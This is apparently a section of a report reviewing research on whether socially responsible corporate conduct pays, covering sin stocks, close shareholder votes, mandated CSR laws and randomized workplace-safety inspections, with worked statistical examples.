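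Total emissions rise with sales, which may explain the premium. Suppose two cement makers are identical until one unexpectedly wins a large order. Its sales, emissions and share price all rise by 20%. A researcher who ranks companies by that year's emissions will find that the higher emitter had the better return. An investor couldn't have used this ranking, because companies publish their emissions only after the year has ended.

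Shaojun Zhang's *Carbon Returns across the Globe* (2025) finds that, after adjusting for the delay in publishing emissions data, the extra return on high emitters' shares is negative in the United States and statistically insignificant worldwide. Past returns therefore provide little support for a carbon premium, but the implied returns on brown shares suggest that investors may still expect one.

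### Shunned industries

The best-known evidence that investors' disapproval raises returns comes from "sin" shares. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) compared American producers of alcohol, tobacco and gambling with similar companies. Institutions held about 23% of the average sin company's shares, compared with 28% for the similar companies. Some institutions, such as pension funds and universities, face public pressure over what they own. Mutual funds, which are freer to buy whatever is cheap, did not hold less of the sin companies.

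Hong and Kacperczyk built a portfolio that bought sin shares and bet against the comparable ones. They then subtracted the return predicted by the portfolio's exposure to four standard factors: the market, small companies, cheap companies and recent winners. The remaining return was 0.26 percentage points a month, or about 3% a year. The return stayed positive when they left out tobacco, whose shares may have benefited from unexpectedly good news about lawsuits.

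Prices are useful here because lucky news during the period affects them less than it affects returns. Relative to measures such as book value, sin shares cost about 15–20% less than similar shares, which Hong and Kacperczyk translate into an extra return of about 2% a year. A lower price raises the return on the same payments, so a share that pays $8 a year forever returns 8% if it costs $100 and 10% if it costs $80.

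Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, proposed that sin stocks earned an extra return because sin companies resembled highly profitable companies and companies that invest cautiously, both of which tend to have higher returns. When they added two newer factors to account for this, the extra return was no longer distinguishable from zero. However, Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021), in *Shunned Stocks and Market States*, found a large extra return even after allowing for seven factors, and it was larger in 2009–2018 than before.

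| Study | Industries | Period | Factors allowed for | Extra return a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Kacperczyk | Alcohol, tobacco, gambling | 1965–2006 | Four | 0.26 points |
| Blitz and Fabozzi | Alcohol, tobacco, weapons | 1963–2016 | Market only | 0.47 points |
| Blitz and Fabozzi | Alcohol, tobacco, weapons | 1963–2016 | With profitability and investment | Not distinguishable from zero |
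| Han and colleagues | Alcohol, tobacco, gambling | 1963–2018 | Seven | 0.43 points |

The choice of companies may partly explain the disagreement. Blitz and Fabozzi's long American sample included weapons companies and had no data on gambling. They also weighted companies by market value, so the largest dominated, whereas Hong and Kacperczyk weighted them equally. If investors mostly neglect the smaller sin companies, the premium would be much easier to find with equal weights.

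Even if the premium is real, it doesn't mean that harmful conduct helps companies. Under Hong and Kacperczyk's explanation, sin companies sell their shares too cheaply, so they pay more for capital. This penalty comes from being in a disapproved industry, so a tobacco company probably can't avoid it by making its factories safer.

### Satisfied employees

Edmans (2011), in *Does the stock market fully value intangibles?*, studied a portfolio of the "100 Best Companies to Work For in America". From 1984 to 2009, it returned 3.5% a year more than the same four factors predicted, and 2.1% more than industry benchmarks. Boustanifar and Kang (2022), in *Employee Satisfaction and Long-Run Stock Returns, 1984–2020*, extended the data to 2020 and found that an equally weighted portfolio earned an excess return of 2% to 2.7% a year.

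The taste model predicts the opposite for shares that investors like to own. Edmans argues that investors underestimated the value of a satisfied workforce and were later surprised by the results. The companies' earnings did beat forecasts more often, and their shares rose more when earnings were announced.

Using share returns also reduces the risk of reverse causation. Profitable companies may treat their employees well because they can afford to, but investors already know about those past profits, so the profits shouldn't lead to high returns later. Good management remains a possible confounder. If investors underestimate good managers, and good managers also keep employees satisfied, the shares will do well even if satisfaction itself has no effect.

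An excess return also measures only the part of a benefit that investors missed. Suppose a satisfied workforce adds $100 million to a company's value, and the share price already includes $60 million of that. Buyers gain only the other $40 million as the results come in. If investors had understood the full benefit, the excess return would have been zero.

### Crises as a test

If goodwill works like insurance, responsible companies should do better in a crisis. A crash also reduces the problem of reverse causation, because it happens too quickly for companies to improve their scores in response.

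In *Social Capital, Trust, and Firm Performance*, Lins, Servaes and Tamayo (2017) found that during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, companies with high responsibility scores had returns four to seven percentage points higher than those with low scores. The high-scoring companies were also more profitable, grew faster and borrowed more. Lins and co-authors concluded that responsible conduct builds trust, which becomes valuable when people stop trusting companies in general.

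In early 2020, the pandemic caused another crash, and companies with high ESG scores again seemed to hold up better. But Demers, Hendrikse, Joos and Lev (2021), in *ESG did not immunize stocks during the COVID-19 crisis*, controlled for industry, risk, finances and spending on intangible assets, such as research, and found that the scores no longer explained returns. Intangible assets did predict higher returns, both during the crash and over all of 2020.

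Differences between industries could have produced the link between scores and returns. Suppose software companies tend to have higher scores than airlines, and software shares fall by 10% while airline shares fall by 50%. High-scoring companies will then lose less on average, even if the score makes no difference within either industry.

The later result weakens the earlier one because it shows that a crash can produce the same pattern without any benefit from responsibility. The companies with high scores in 2008 may also have differed from the rest in other ways that happened to matter in that crisis. Lins and co-authors compared many companies in a single crash, so adding more companies would not have shown whether the pattern would recur in another.

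The trust explanation could still be right. The financial crisis began with the conduct of banks and damaged trust in business, whereas the pandemic closed restaurants and airports regardless of how their owners behaved. Responsibility could plausibly protect a company in a crisis of trust but not in a public health crisis. The insurance would then be much narrower, though, and only one of the two crises would support it. Boustanifar and Kang found that companies with satisfied employees did particularly well in crises, which supports the general argument but concerns a more specific kind of conduct.

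### How an event study works

Portfolio studies follow shares for years, during which many things affect their prices. An event study measures only how much a share price moved when particular news came out.

The researcher first finds the date when investors learned the news, which may be earlier than the official announcement. Next, they use earlier returns, often from about a year of trading, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. They use this estimate to calculate a normal return for the day of the news, then subtract it from the actual return to get the abnormal return. Finally, they average the abnormal returns over many similar events and check whether the average is larger than chance would usually produce.

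Suppose a chemical company worth $50 billion has an explosion. Its shares normally move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day of the explosion, the market falls by 1% and the company's shares fall by 4.2%. The normal return is −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −3%. This means the news has reduced investors' estimate of the company's value by about $1.5 billion.

If the news leaks over several days, the researcher has to add up the abnormal returns for all of those days. A longer window captures more of the reaction but also includes more unrelated news.

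Philipp Krüger's *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth* (2015) applied the method to roughly 2,100 news items about American companies' conduct between 2001 and 2007. Share prices fell sharply on bad news, such as a pollution scandal, and on average also fell slightly on good news.

Investors reacted to good news in opposite ways depending on why the company seemed to be acting, so an average across all the good news would have hidden both reactions. They welcomed it when the company had a history of treating people badly and might be repairing the damage. They reacted negatively when the good deed looked more like managers spending the owners' money for their own benefit, as Friedman feared.

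Share prices' strong response to bad news doesn't prove that preventing it would have been profitable. Like studies of discovered wrongdoing, the sample leaves out companies that took the same risk and had no scandal.

Companies also choose when to do good deeds, so investors may learn something else from the announcement. They might infer from a large donation that the company has more cash than they thought, or that its managers have run out of profitable projects. Comparing companies where a shareholder proposal narrowly passed with those where one narrowly failed reduces this problem, because the two groups were similar before the vote.

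### What one event can reveal

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study of a single event usually has low power, because share prices move every day for other reasons.

Suppose the abnormal return on a company's shares has a standard deviation of 3% on an ordinary day. At the usual 5% significance level, a move has to be larger than 1.96 × 3 = 5.9% to stand out from ordinary days. If the true effect is exactly that large, unrelated news will push the observed move below the threshold half the time. The true effect has to be about (1.96 + 0.84) × 3 = 8.4% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

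Averaging over *n* independent events divides these figures by the square root of *n*.

| Number of events | Smallest average move that is significant | Average effect detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| 25 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

If the news comes out over three days, the standard deviation of the total return is 3% × √3 = 5.2%, so a single event has to move the price by more than 10% to stand out from normal variation. Events on the same day also provide less evidence than the table implies. A new safety law may affect fifty companies, but any other news about their industry that day would move all fifty share prices together.

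For a company worth $1 trillion, a 6% move is about $60 billion. The 30-day release delay considered earlier cost an AI developer about $276 million in sales, or less than 0.03% of that value. A researcher would need more than 90,000 independent events to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The delay might reduce the company's value by far more if investors thought it would lose its lead, and an event study could detect that loss if it were large enough. But if the price doesn't move noticeably, the researcher can't conclude that the delay cost little.

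### What share prices leave out

Share prices reflect what investors expect shareholders to receive. They reflect harm to other people only if investors expect it to cost the company money, through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, or if investors dislike owning the shares because of it.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the owners can lose no more than the $10 billion their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $100 million. A $200 million precaution that removed the risk would therefore reduce the company's value by at least $100 million, even though it prevented $1 billion of expected damage. If the company announced that it was cancelling the precaution, its share price should rise.

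Share prices may not reflect the harm a company does to others, even if investors care about the victims. In Pástor and colleagues' model, investors can care about companies' total effect on society, but each investor is too small to change that total by buying or selling. This concern therefore gives them no reason to choose one share over another, and it doesn't affect prices. In the model, investors' views about harm affect prices only if investors dislike owning the harmful company's shares, and the size of that dislike need not match the size of the harm.

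## Natural experiments on social responsibility

A company that decides to become more responsible usually has a reason, such as a good year or a new chief executive, and that reason may also affect its profit. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which something outside the company's control changes its conduct almost at random. Some regulators assign safety inspections by lottery, but most studies of social responsibility have to rely on close votes, new laws and tax changes.

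### Proposals that barely pass

Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, for instance asking the company to report on its carbon emissions. A company where a proposal gets 50.2% of the vote should be much like one where it gets 49.8%, whereas a company where it gets 90% probably differs in many ways from one where it gets 10%. Regression discontinuity therefore compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it.

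Cases that are this close to the cut-off are usually too few, so researchers fit a line to the cases on each side and extend both lines to it. Suppose share prices rise on average by 0.1% after votes of 46%, 0.2% after votes of 48%, 1.3% after votes of 52% and 1.4% after votes of 54%. At 50%, the line for failed votes gives a rise of 0.3% and the line for passed votes gives 1.2%, so the estimated effect of passing is 0.9 percentage points.

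The key assumption is that nothing else about the companies changes abruptly at the cut-off. It fails if somebody can tell which way a vote is about to go and change the result.

Close votes also help with a problem in event studies: prices already reflect what investors expect. Suppose a proposal would add 2% to a company's value and investors give it a 50% chance of passing. The price already includes a 1% gain before the vote. It then rises by about 1% if the proposal passes and falls by about 1% if it fails, so the gap between the two outcomes is the full 2%.

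*Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (Flammer 2015) applied the method to roughly 2,700 social and environmental proposals from 1997 to 2012. Proposals that narrowly passed raised the share price by 0.92% on the day of the vote, compared with those that narrowly failed. Such proposals don't bind the company. Flammer estimated that passing raised the chance of adoption by about 50 percentage points, which would mean that adopting a proposal raises the share price by about 1.8%. Return on assets, labor productivity, sales growth, and the ratio of the company's market value to the book value of its assets all rose afterwards.

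This is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation between scores and profits, if the companies on either side of 50% are alike.

### Who wins close votes

*How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (Bach and Metzger, 2019) found that management wins a suspiciously large share of close votes. An earlier version, *Are Shareholder Votes Rigged?* (2016), has the fullest account of how this happens. It covers 4,442 proposals on corporate governance, such as rules for electing directors, from 2003 to 2016. About 75% more proposals finished with between 49% and 50% of the vote than with between 50% and 51%. Without interference, the two numbers should be nearly equal.

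Management can often see the running tally before the meeting, while the proposal's sponsors usually can't, so it knows when a few more friendly votes would be enough. Chief executives can also vote their own shares, and they were about four times as likely to exercise a large block of share options before a contested vote as in a month without a meeting. Bach and Metzger found the imbalance mainly where turnout was high and for the kinds of proposal that companies usually carry out after losing. They found no clear sign of it in the years before 2003, when companies mostly ignored the votes they lost.

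Manipulation of close votes can bias an estimate in either direction. Suppose twenty proposals are on course to pass with 51% of the vote. Ten would raise their company's value by 1% and ten would lower it by 1%, so the average effect is zero. If managers defeat six of the harmful ones at the last moment, fourteen pass, and their average effect is (10 − 4)/14, or about +0.4%. If managers instead defeat six of the beneficial ones because those threaten their own position, the average is −0.4%. Bach and Metzger say that finding manipulation means close votes are no longer a gold standard, but doesn't prove that a given estimate is biased.

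It isn't clear how far the objection applies to Flammer, because Bach and Metzger studied governance proposals, not social ones, and six of Flammer's sixteen years fall before 2003. *The impact of ESG on financial performance* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2022) repeated Flammer's study with votes from 2006 to 2018 and found no jump in the number of social proposals at the cut-off. Pension funds and socially minded investment funds sponsored about half of the close proposals in its data, and Bach and Metzger found no significant manipulation when the sponsor was an institution.

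That test has little power, though. Between 2006 and 2019, only 24 social proposals finished within 1.5 percentage points of the cut-off. If management won these close votes as often as it does on governance proposals, we would expect it to win about 15 and lose 9. Tossing 24 fair coins produces a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time, so a researcher could easily miss manipulation on that scale.

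It can also be hard to tell whether a proposal passed, because some companies count abstentions as votes against. If 48% of votes are in favor, 45% are against and 7% are abstentions, the proposal has 51.6% of the votes for and against but only 48% of the total. A researcher who leaves out abstentions at a company that counts them will record a pass when the proposal failed.

Xu and colleagues repeated Flammer's study and confirmed only half of the result. They estimated a 1.22% gain on the voting day but found no significant improvement in performance over the following one to four years. They suggest that passing a proposal may be symbolic. For a company worth $50 billion, 1.22% is about $600 million, which seems a lot for a vote that may lead only to a new report.

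The small number of close votes may have exaggerated the gain. Xu and colleagues had 73 proposals within five points of the cut-off, and abnormal returns on the voting day had a standard deviation of 2%. If half of the proposals passed, a simple comparison of those that passed with those that failed would need a gap of about 0.9 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 0.5%, fewer than one in five such studies would detect it, and each one that did would report a gain of at least 0.9%. In Xu and colleagues' simplest comparisons, the gap was between 0.8 and 1.0 points at every margin around the cut-off, from fifteen points down to one, but it was never significant at the usual 5% level.

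The effects of individual proposals may also differ widely from the average. *The Costs and Benefits of Shareholder Democracy* (Gantchev and Giannetti, 2021) found that proposals from the most active individual sponsors lower company value if they pass, while proposals at companies with better-informed shareholders raise it on average.

Ballotpedia (2026) reported in June that no ESG-related proposal had passed in the 2026 season, and that the number of such proposals had peaked at 322 in 2023. Unless new proposals pass, researchers cannot use this method to test whether investors still react as they did in Flammer's sample.

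### When the government decides

Laws can change conduct at many companies at once. Researchers often study them with difference-in-differences, which compares the change at affected companies with the change at unaffected ones:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose return on assets falls from 6% to 4.5% at companies covered by a law, and from 5% to 4.2% at other companies over the same period. The estimated effect of the law is −1.5 − (−0.8) = −0.7 percentage points. The method assumes that without the law, returns would have changed by the same amount in both groups, though they can start at different levels. If the covered companies export more and exports are collapsing, part of the 0.7-point difference comes from the export slump.

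A 2013 Indian law requires companies above certain thresholds for profit, sales or net worth to spend at least 2% of their average net profit over the previous three years on social causes or, according to ISBInsight, explain why they haven't. Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, combined an event study with a regression discontinuity at the thresholds. They estimated that the law reduced share prices by an average of 4.1% at the companies it forced to spend.

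That is more than the spending alone should cost. If a company gives away 2% of its profit forever and gets nothing in return, its shares should fall by about 2%, or 3% if it pays a third of its profit in tax and can't deduct the donations. Many companies already gave something voluntarily, which makes the extra burden smaller.

Administrative costs may explain part of the gap. According to Oxford Law Blogs, companies usually become subject to the law when their profit passes 50 million rupees, which Columbia Business School converts to $678,000. A company at that threshold has to donate about 1 million rupees, or $14,000. It also needs a board committee, a policy and a report. If those cost another $14,000 a year, the total would be close to 4% of profit. Administrative costs wouldn't explain a 4% fall at a company a hundred times larger, but its investors may have feared that the government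 would ask for more later. The estimate could also be too high.

Compulsory spending has other disadvantages for a company. Palmer, Oates and Portney's argument about environmental rules implies that the law mostly adds donations that don't pay for themselves. The law also limits companies to a list of approved causes, such as education and poverty reduction, which may not be the ones their workers or customers care about. And because every large company has to donate, people can infer little about any one company's character from its donations, so the donations should earn less trust. In Manchiraju and Rajgopal's study, the law did not hurt companies that spent more on advertising, possibly because they were better at turning donations into goodwill.

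Rajgopal also told Columbia Business School that companies "start doing the bare minimum" and game the system. A company that keeps its reported profit just below 50 million rupees is choosing its side of the cutoff, as a manager does by finding a few extra votes. Sorting companies by the profits they reported before the law reduces this problem in a study of share prices, but helps less in a study of later conduct, because companies have had time to adjust.

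China's 2008 rule required disclosure rather than spending. The Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges told selected companies to publish reports on their social conduct. These included companies in Shanghai's corporate governance index, financial companies, companies also listed abroad and members of a leading Shenzhen share index. Chen, Hung and Wang, in *The Effect of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Firm Profitability and Social Externalities* (2018), used difference-in-differences and found that these companies' profitability fell relative to that of other companies. Industrial wastewater and sulfur dioxide emissions fell in the cities that the rule affected most.

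If both findings are right, the owners paid for benefits that went largely to other people, even though nobody had ordered the companies to spend anything. Companies may have cleaned up to avoid having to publish embarrassing figures. However, the rule arrived in the middle of the global financial crisis, which may have hurt banks and companies with foreign shareholders differently from the companies used for comparison.

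### When money or weak oversight comes first

Other natural experiments test whether causation runs in the opposite direction, by measuring how a company's conduct changes when its finances or its managers' incentives change.

*Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness* (2012), by Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and José Scheinkman, uses the internet bubble of the late 1990s as a natural experiment. During the bubble, companies that had been short of money could raise it easily. Their responsibility scores rose temporarily compared with those of companies that had always had enough. The scores of constrained companies also rose more when their own share prices rose. This supports the slack resources theory, in which profit pays for responsible conduct.

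The bubble also made skilled workers hard to find, so some young companies may have improved working conditions to keep their staff. That would be a business reason for responsible conduct.

Ing-Haw Cheng, Hong and Kelly Shue looked at who pays for responsible conduct in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?* (2013). In 2003, the United States cut the tax on dividends, which made it more expensive for managers who owned shares to give away the company's money. Suppose a manager owns 5% of a company and the tax falls from 35% to 15%. If the company would otherwise have paid the money out as dividends, each $100 it donates costs the manager $3.25 before the cut and $4.25 after it.

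After the cut, responsibility scores fell more at companies whose managers owned a moderate share than at those whose managers owned almost none or a very large stake. This is where the cut should matter most, because a manager with almost no shares would hardly notice it and one with a very large stake already has a strong reason not to waste money. The result fits Friedman's prediction that costly responsible conduct is most common where managers are spending other people's money.

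Cheng and co-authors also found that responsibility scores grew more slowly after proposals to strengthen shareholders' control narrowly passed. This finding is open to question, because Bach and Metzger studied manipulation in this kind of vote and name the paper among those they cast doubt on. The evidence from the tax cut doesn't depend on votes.

The two studies point to opposite biases in simple correlations between responsibility and profit. Such correlations will make responsibility look more profitable than it is if companies become more responsible when they have money to spare, and less profitable if badly supervised managers waste money in general and also give more of it away. A correlation near zero could combine both biases with a real positive or negative effect. Neither study shows that responsible conduct can't be profitable.

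### A choice at one company and a rule for all

The studies measured the effects of different changes on different companies.

| Study | What changed | For whom | Estimate | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flammer | A social proposal narrowly passed | American companies, 1997–2012 | Share price +0.92%; higher profitability later | Companies whose shareholders were almost evenly split |
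| Xu and colleagues | A social proposal narrowly passed | American companies, 2006–2018 | Share price +1.22%; no significant later change | Companies whose shareholders were almost evenly split |
| Manchiraju and Rajgopal | A law required spending of 2% of profit | Indian companies above a threshold | Share price −4.1% | Mainly companies near the thresholds |
| Chen, Hung and Wang | A rule required social reports | Selected Chinese listed companies | Lower profitability; less local pollution | The kinds of company the exchanges selected |
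| Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman | Raising money became easier | Companies short of money | Higher responsibility scores | Companies that a lack of money had held back |
| Cheng, Hong and Shue | Giving became costlier for managers with shares | American companies after a 2003 tax cut | Lower responsibility scores | Companies whose managers owned a moderate stake |

The gains in the first two rows and the losses in the next two can all be real. Suppose ten companies could each adopt a precaution that costs $1 million a year. It would bring the first company $0.2 million a year, the second $0.4 million, and so on up to $2 million for the tenth. Without a law, the six companies that would get back at least $1 million adopt it, for an average net gain of $0.5 million each. If a law then forces the other four to adopt it, they lose an average of $0.5 million each.

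A researcher would conclude from studying the volunteers that the precaution makes money, but from studying the law that it loses money. The average gain across all ten companies is $0.1 million. To predict the result at a particular company, we would also need to know where it stands in the line.

Close votes should mostly occur at companies where the case for a proposal is finely balanced, those near the fifth company in the line. In theory, the effect there should be close to zero. Flammer's positive result therefore implies that managers, who usually oppose such proposals, were turning down profitable changes. That is more plausible for cheap changes than for precautions that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

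Investors reacted differently to a decision that could expose many companies to climate proposals at once. *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues, 2025) studied the American securities regulator's unexpected decision in 2021 to let more of these proposals go to a vote. Shares of companies with high carbon emissions had negative abnormal returns on the announcement. This result is consistent with Flammer's, because the decision affected companies whose shareholders would never have come close to passing a proposal, and investors may also have read it as a sign of stricter climate policy to come.

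As with the two chemical manufacturers, a cost that a law imposes on every rival may leave their competitive positions unchanged. The Indian estimate of −4.1% measures a loss of value, so it can't show whether the companies lost customers to competitors.

Even a voluntary step can affect rivals, which complicates the comparison. Farida, Lin and Yang (2025), in *The Spillover of Corporate ES on Bank Loan Cost*, found that when shareholders approved an environmental or social proposal at one company, similar companies paid 0.38 percentage points more on average for bank loans over the following year, or $3.8 million on a $1 billion loan. A difference-in-differences study that used those companies for comparison would show a 0.38-point advantage for the first company even if its own loan costs had not changed.

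This is interference, in which treating one company changes the outcomes of the companies it is compared with. The 0.38 points would be a real relative gain in a study of competitive position, but an error in a study of whether responsible conduct lowers a company's own costs. The effect came mainly from banks with less expertise in environmental and social risks or weaker reasons to price them, so it may shrink as banks learn.

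Size thresholds in AI laws could give researchers a cut-off like India's, but the result would apply to developers that the law had compelled to act. A developer deciding whether to delay a release on its own would need to know what happens when its rivals don't have to do the same.

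## Studies of workplace safety and firm survival

Workplace safety resembles costly safety investment at an AI developer more closely than any other well-studied kind of responsible conduct. Machine guards, training and slower production lines cost money immediately, and most of their benefit is accidents that don't happen. Regulators and insurers have counted workplace injuries for decades, and some regulators have randomly selected workplaces to inspect.

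Companies generally don't track what they spend on safety, as Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) point out in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*. One exception is Patterson-UTI Drilling, which estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, or 7% of its total income. So researchers usually have to infer a company's safety effort from its injuries, or study something that ought to change that effort, such as an inspection.

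### Inspections by lottery in California

A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces is misleading. Inspectors often go where someone has just been hurt, and such workplaces tend to have lasting safety problems, so inspections can appear to cause injuries. But injuries often fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, which can make inspections that have no effect appear to prevent them.

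Between 1996 and 2006, California's regulator, Cal/OSHA, avoided both problems by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. All belonged to single-plant firms with at least ten employees. The researchers matched each firm with the eligible firm closest in employment in the same industry and region.

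The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which are insurance claims for injured workers' medical care and part of their lost wages. Companies also keep injury logs for inspectors, but an inspection often makes a company keep more complete logs, which would make it look more dangerous afterwards.

Relative to their matches, the inspected firms saw injuries fall by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fall by 26%. The published 95% confidence intervals appear to be in logarithms. Converted to percentages, they run from 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs. The reduction in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined.

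Levine (2012) also gave intervals for the financial results, in testimony to Congress under the same title. These intervals show how large a loss the study could have missed.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of inspection | Worst result inside the 95% interval | Loss with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% | 4.5% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% | 3.6% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% | 12% |
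| Share of firms that closed | −1.2 points (4.4% against 5.6%) | +1.8 points | about 4 points |

The last column follows from the width of each interval. The interval for closures is a rough calculation that treats the two groups as independent samples. Credit ratings didn't change detectably either.

Large job losses are therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a substantial loss of sales. For a firm with $5 million in annual sales and a 10% profit margin, an 8.4% fall in sales would reduce profit by about $42,000 a year. Workers' compensation costs averaged $25,253 a year at the firms in the study, so a 26% reduction saves about $6,600. The lost profit would be more than six times that direct saving.

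Levine's own estimate of the benefit is much larger, at $98,000 to $197,000 per inspection over five years for employers and their insurers. Most of it comes from assuming that every dollar of compensation costs brings another $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production. That range comes from an insurer's survey of executives. The estimate also leaves out what firms spent to comply. A firm that paid $30,000 a year for new guards and training could have lost money overall without any visible change in its sales, payroll or credit rating, so finding no detectable harm to the business doesn't show that compliance was free, let alone profitable.

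CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's research review service, rates the study's causal evidence as only moderate, although Levine calls it a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evaluation. The regulator chose firms by lottery, but the researchers didn't know which other firms had been in it, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to inspect. If they skipped firms that were about to close, some of those firms could have ended up in the comparison group and made the inspected firms look healthier. The two groups had similar levels and trends before the inspections, which makes a serious bias less likely.

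### The federal trial

The same researchers then studied a program run by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that targeted workplaces with two to four times the national average injury rate. For many of them, a lottery determined which were inspected in a given year. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports that it covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010 and compared those the lottery chose with those it didn't, so the researchers didn't have to build a comparison group.

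The researchers specified their main test before analysing the data. Over four years, being chosen led to 3% fewer injuries that kept a worker off the job, with a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. They found no significant effect on sales, employment or survival.

The 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because only about 80% of the chosen workplaces received one. The effect per inspection is closer to 3%/0.8, or about 4%. OSHA also inspected 24% of the other workplaces within the following three years. If the timing of inspections didn't matter, the relevant difference in inspection rates would be 56 percentage points (80 − 24), and the effect would be 3%/0.56, or about 5%.

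The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction, compared with 0.8 over four years in the earlier analysis. Both sets of figures imply roughly five serious injuries a year at a typical workplace, so the estimates differ because of how the researchers calculated the effect, not because of different starting injury rates. An advantage of the earlier figure is that nobody could have chosen the method after seeing the result, but later inspections in the comparison group probably make it too low.

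AISP's *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* put the trial's cost at about $153,000. That was low for a trial of its size because OSHA had already run the lottery and various agencies were already collecting the data.

### Safety that costs very little

Inspections might do firms little financial harm because many firms haven't taken cheap precautions. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* (Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Chile that supports this explanation. The researchers worked with the country's largest workplace-safety organisation and 12,761 firms with up to 50 workers. Managers in the treatment group received a letter about teamwork and pamphlets to share with their staff. The pamphlets described the firm's main hazards and how to reduce them.

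Accidents per worker fell by 15% compared with firms that received nothing, and firms didn't hire more people to achieve this. Almost all of the improvement came from firms that already had some safety practices but lacked others. Brahm and colleagues suggest that firms with very poor safety first needed expensive basics, and that those with very good safety could gain little more from a pamphlet. The trial didn't measure profit, but it does show that cost isn't the only reason firms skip precautions, which the Porter hypothesis requires. However, it offers little guidance about expensive precautions for firms that have already taken the cheap ones.

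### The Oregon study

By contrast, *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020), a much larger study, found that organisations that provided a safe workplace were less likely to survive and survived for less time. It followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years.

Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds* describes a study that measured safety using disabling claims, in which an injured worker misses at least three days of work or may be permanently disabled. An organisation with no claims counted as safe, and higher claim costs indicated more frequent or more severe injuries. An organisation counted as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner.

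Organisations with claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, and the gap was widest among older and larger organisations. Among those with more than 100 employees, having claims was associated with better survival until claims reached just over $9 million a quarter, a level almost none would ever reach. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees saw little or no benefit from having claims, and high claim costs were more likely to hurt young, small or fast-growing organisations.

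Rosbach (2020), in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds*, goes too far in reporting that the data refute the idea that improving worker safety improves profits. The study measured survival rather than profits. Rosbach also reports that it couldn't show why organisations with claims survive longer, and several explanations don't involve any saving on safety.

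**Exposure.** An organisation can go without a claim because it is safe, because it is small or because it hasn't existed for long. Claims Journal's *Oregon Report Keys in on Disabling Claims for Occupational Injuries* (2024) gives a rate of about 1.1 disabling claims per 100 workers a year for most of the period since 2013. If every employer were equally dangerous and claims occurred at random at that rate, these would be the chances of having none:

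| | Open for 2 years | Open for 5 years | Open for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 workers | 80% | 58% | 11% |
| 100 workers | 11% | 0.4% | almost zero |

Suppose 1,000 equally dangerous firms have 10 workers each. Half close after two years and half after twenty, for reasons unrelated to safety. About 543 firms will have a claim before they close, and they last 17 years on average, compared with four years for the other 457. Claims appear to quadruple a firm's life because a firm that closes early has little time to have one. With 100 workers per firm, the ratio is even larger, as firms with a claim last 11.5 years on average and those without one last two.

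Researchers can avoid this mistake by treating a firm as claim-free until its first claim and comparing it with other firms of the same age. In the example, the gap then disappears. Pagell and colleagues probably did something like this, because *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* cites work on characteristics that change over time and its $9 million threshold is quarterly. This method wouldn't account for firms that shrink before they close. If a firm goes from 100 workers to 20 in its last year, its chance of having a claim in a given quarter falls from 24% to 5%. Unless the analysis adjusts for the smaller workforce in that same quarter, firms will appear to become safer as they approach closure.

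Larger organisations have more claims and tend to last longer, which can bias comparisons of survival. Comparing organisations of similar size removes this bias only if the size groups are narrow. An employer with 1,000 workers is almost certain to have a claim in a given year, while one with 100 has a 33% chance of having none. In a group of employers with "more than 100 employees", those without claims would therefore mostly be the smallest.

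Growing companies are less likely to close, but they also hire more new workers, who get hurt more easily. In the State of Oregon's *Table 17. Accepted disabling claims by industry (NAICS) and tenure, Oregon 2024*, workers in their first year on the job made 7,464 (40%) of the 18,594 claims with a known length of service. Pagell and colleagues controlled for growth and staff turnover, sometimes through proxies, and found that fast-growing organisations were among those harmed by high claim costs. Growth is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

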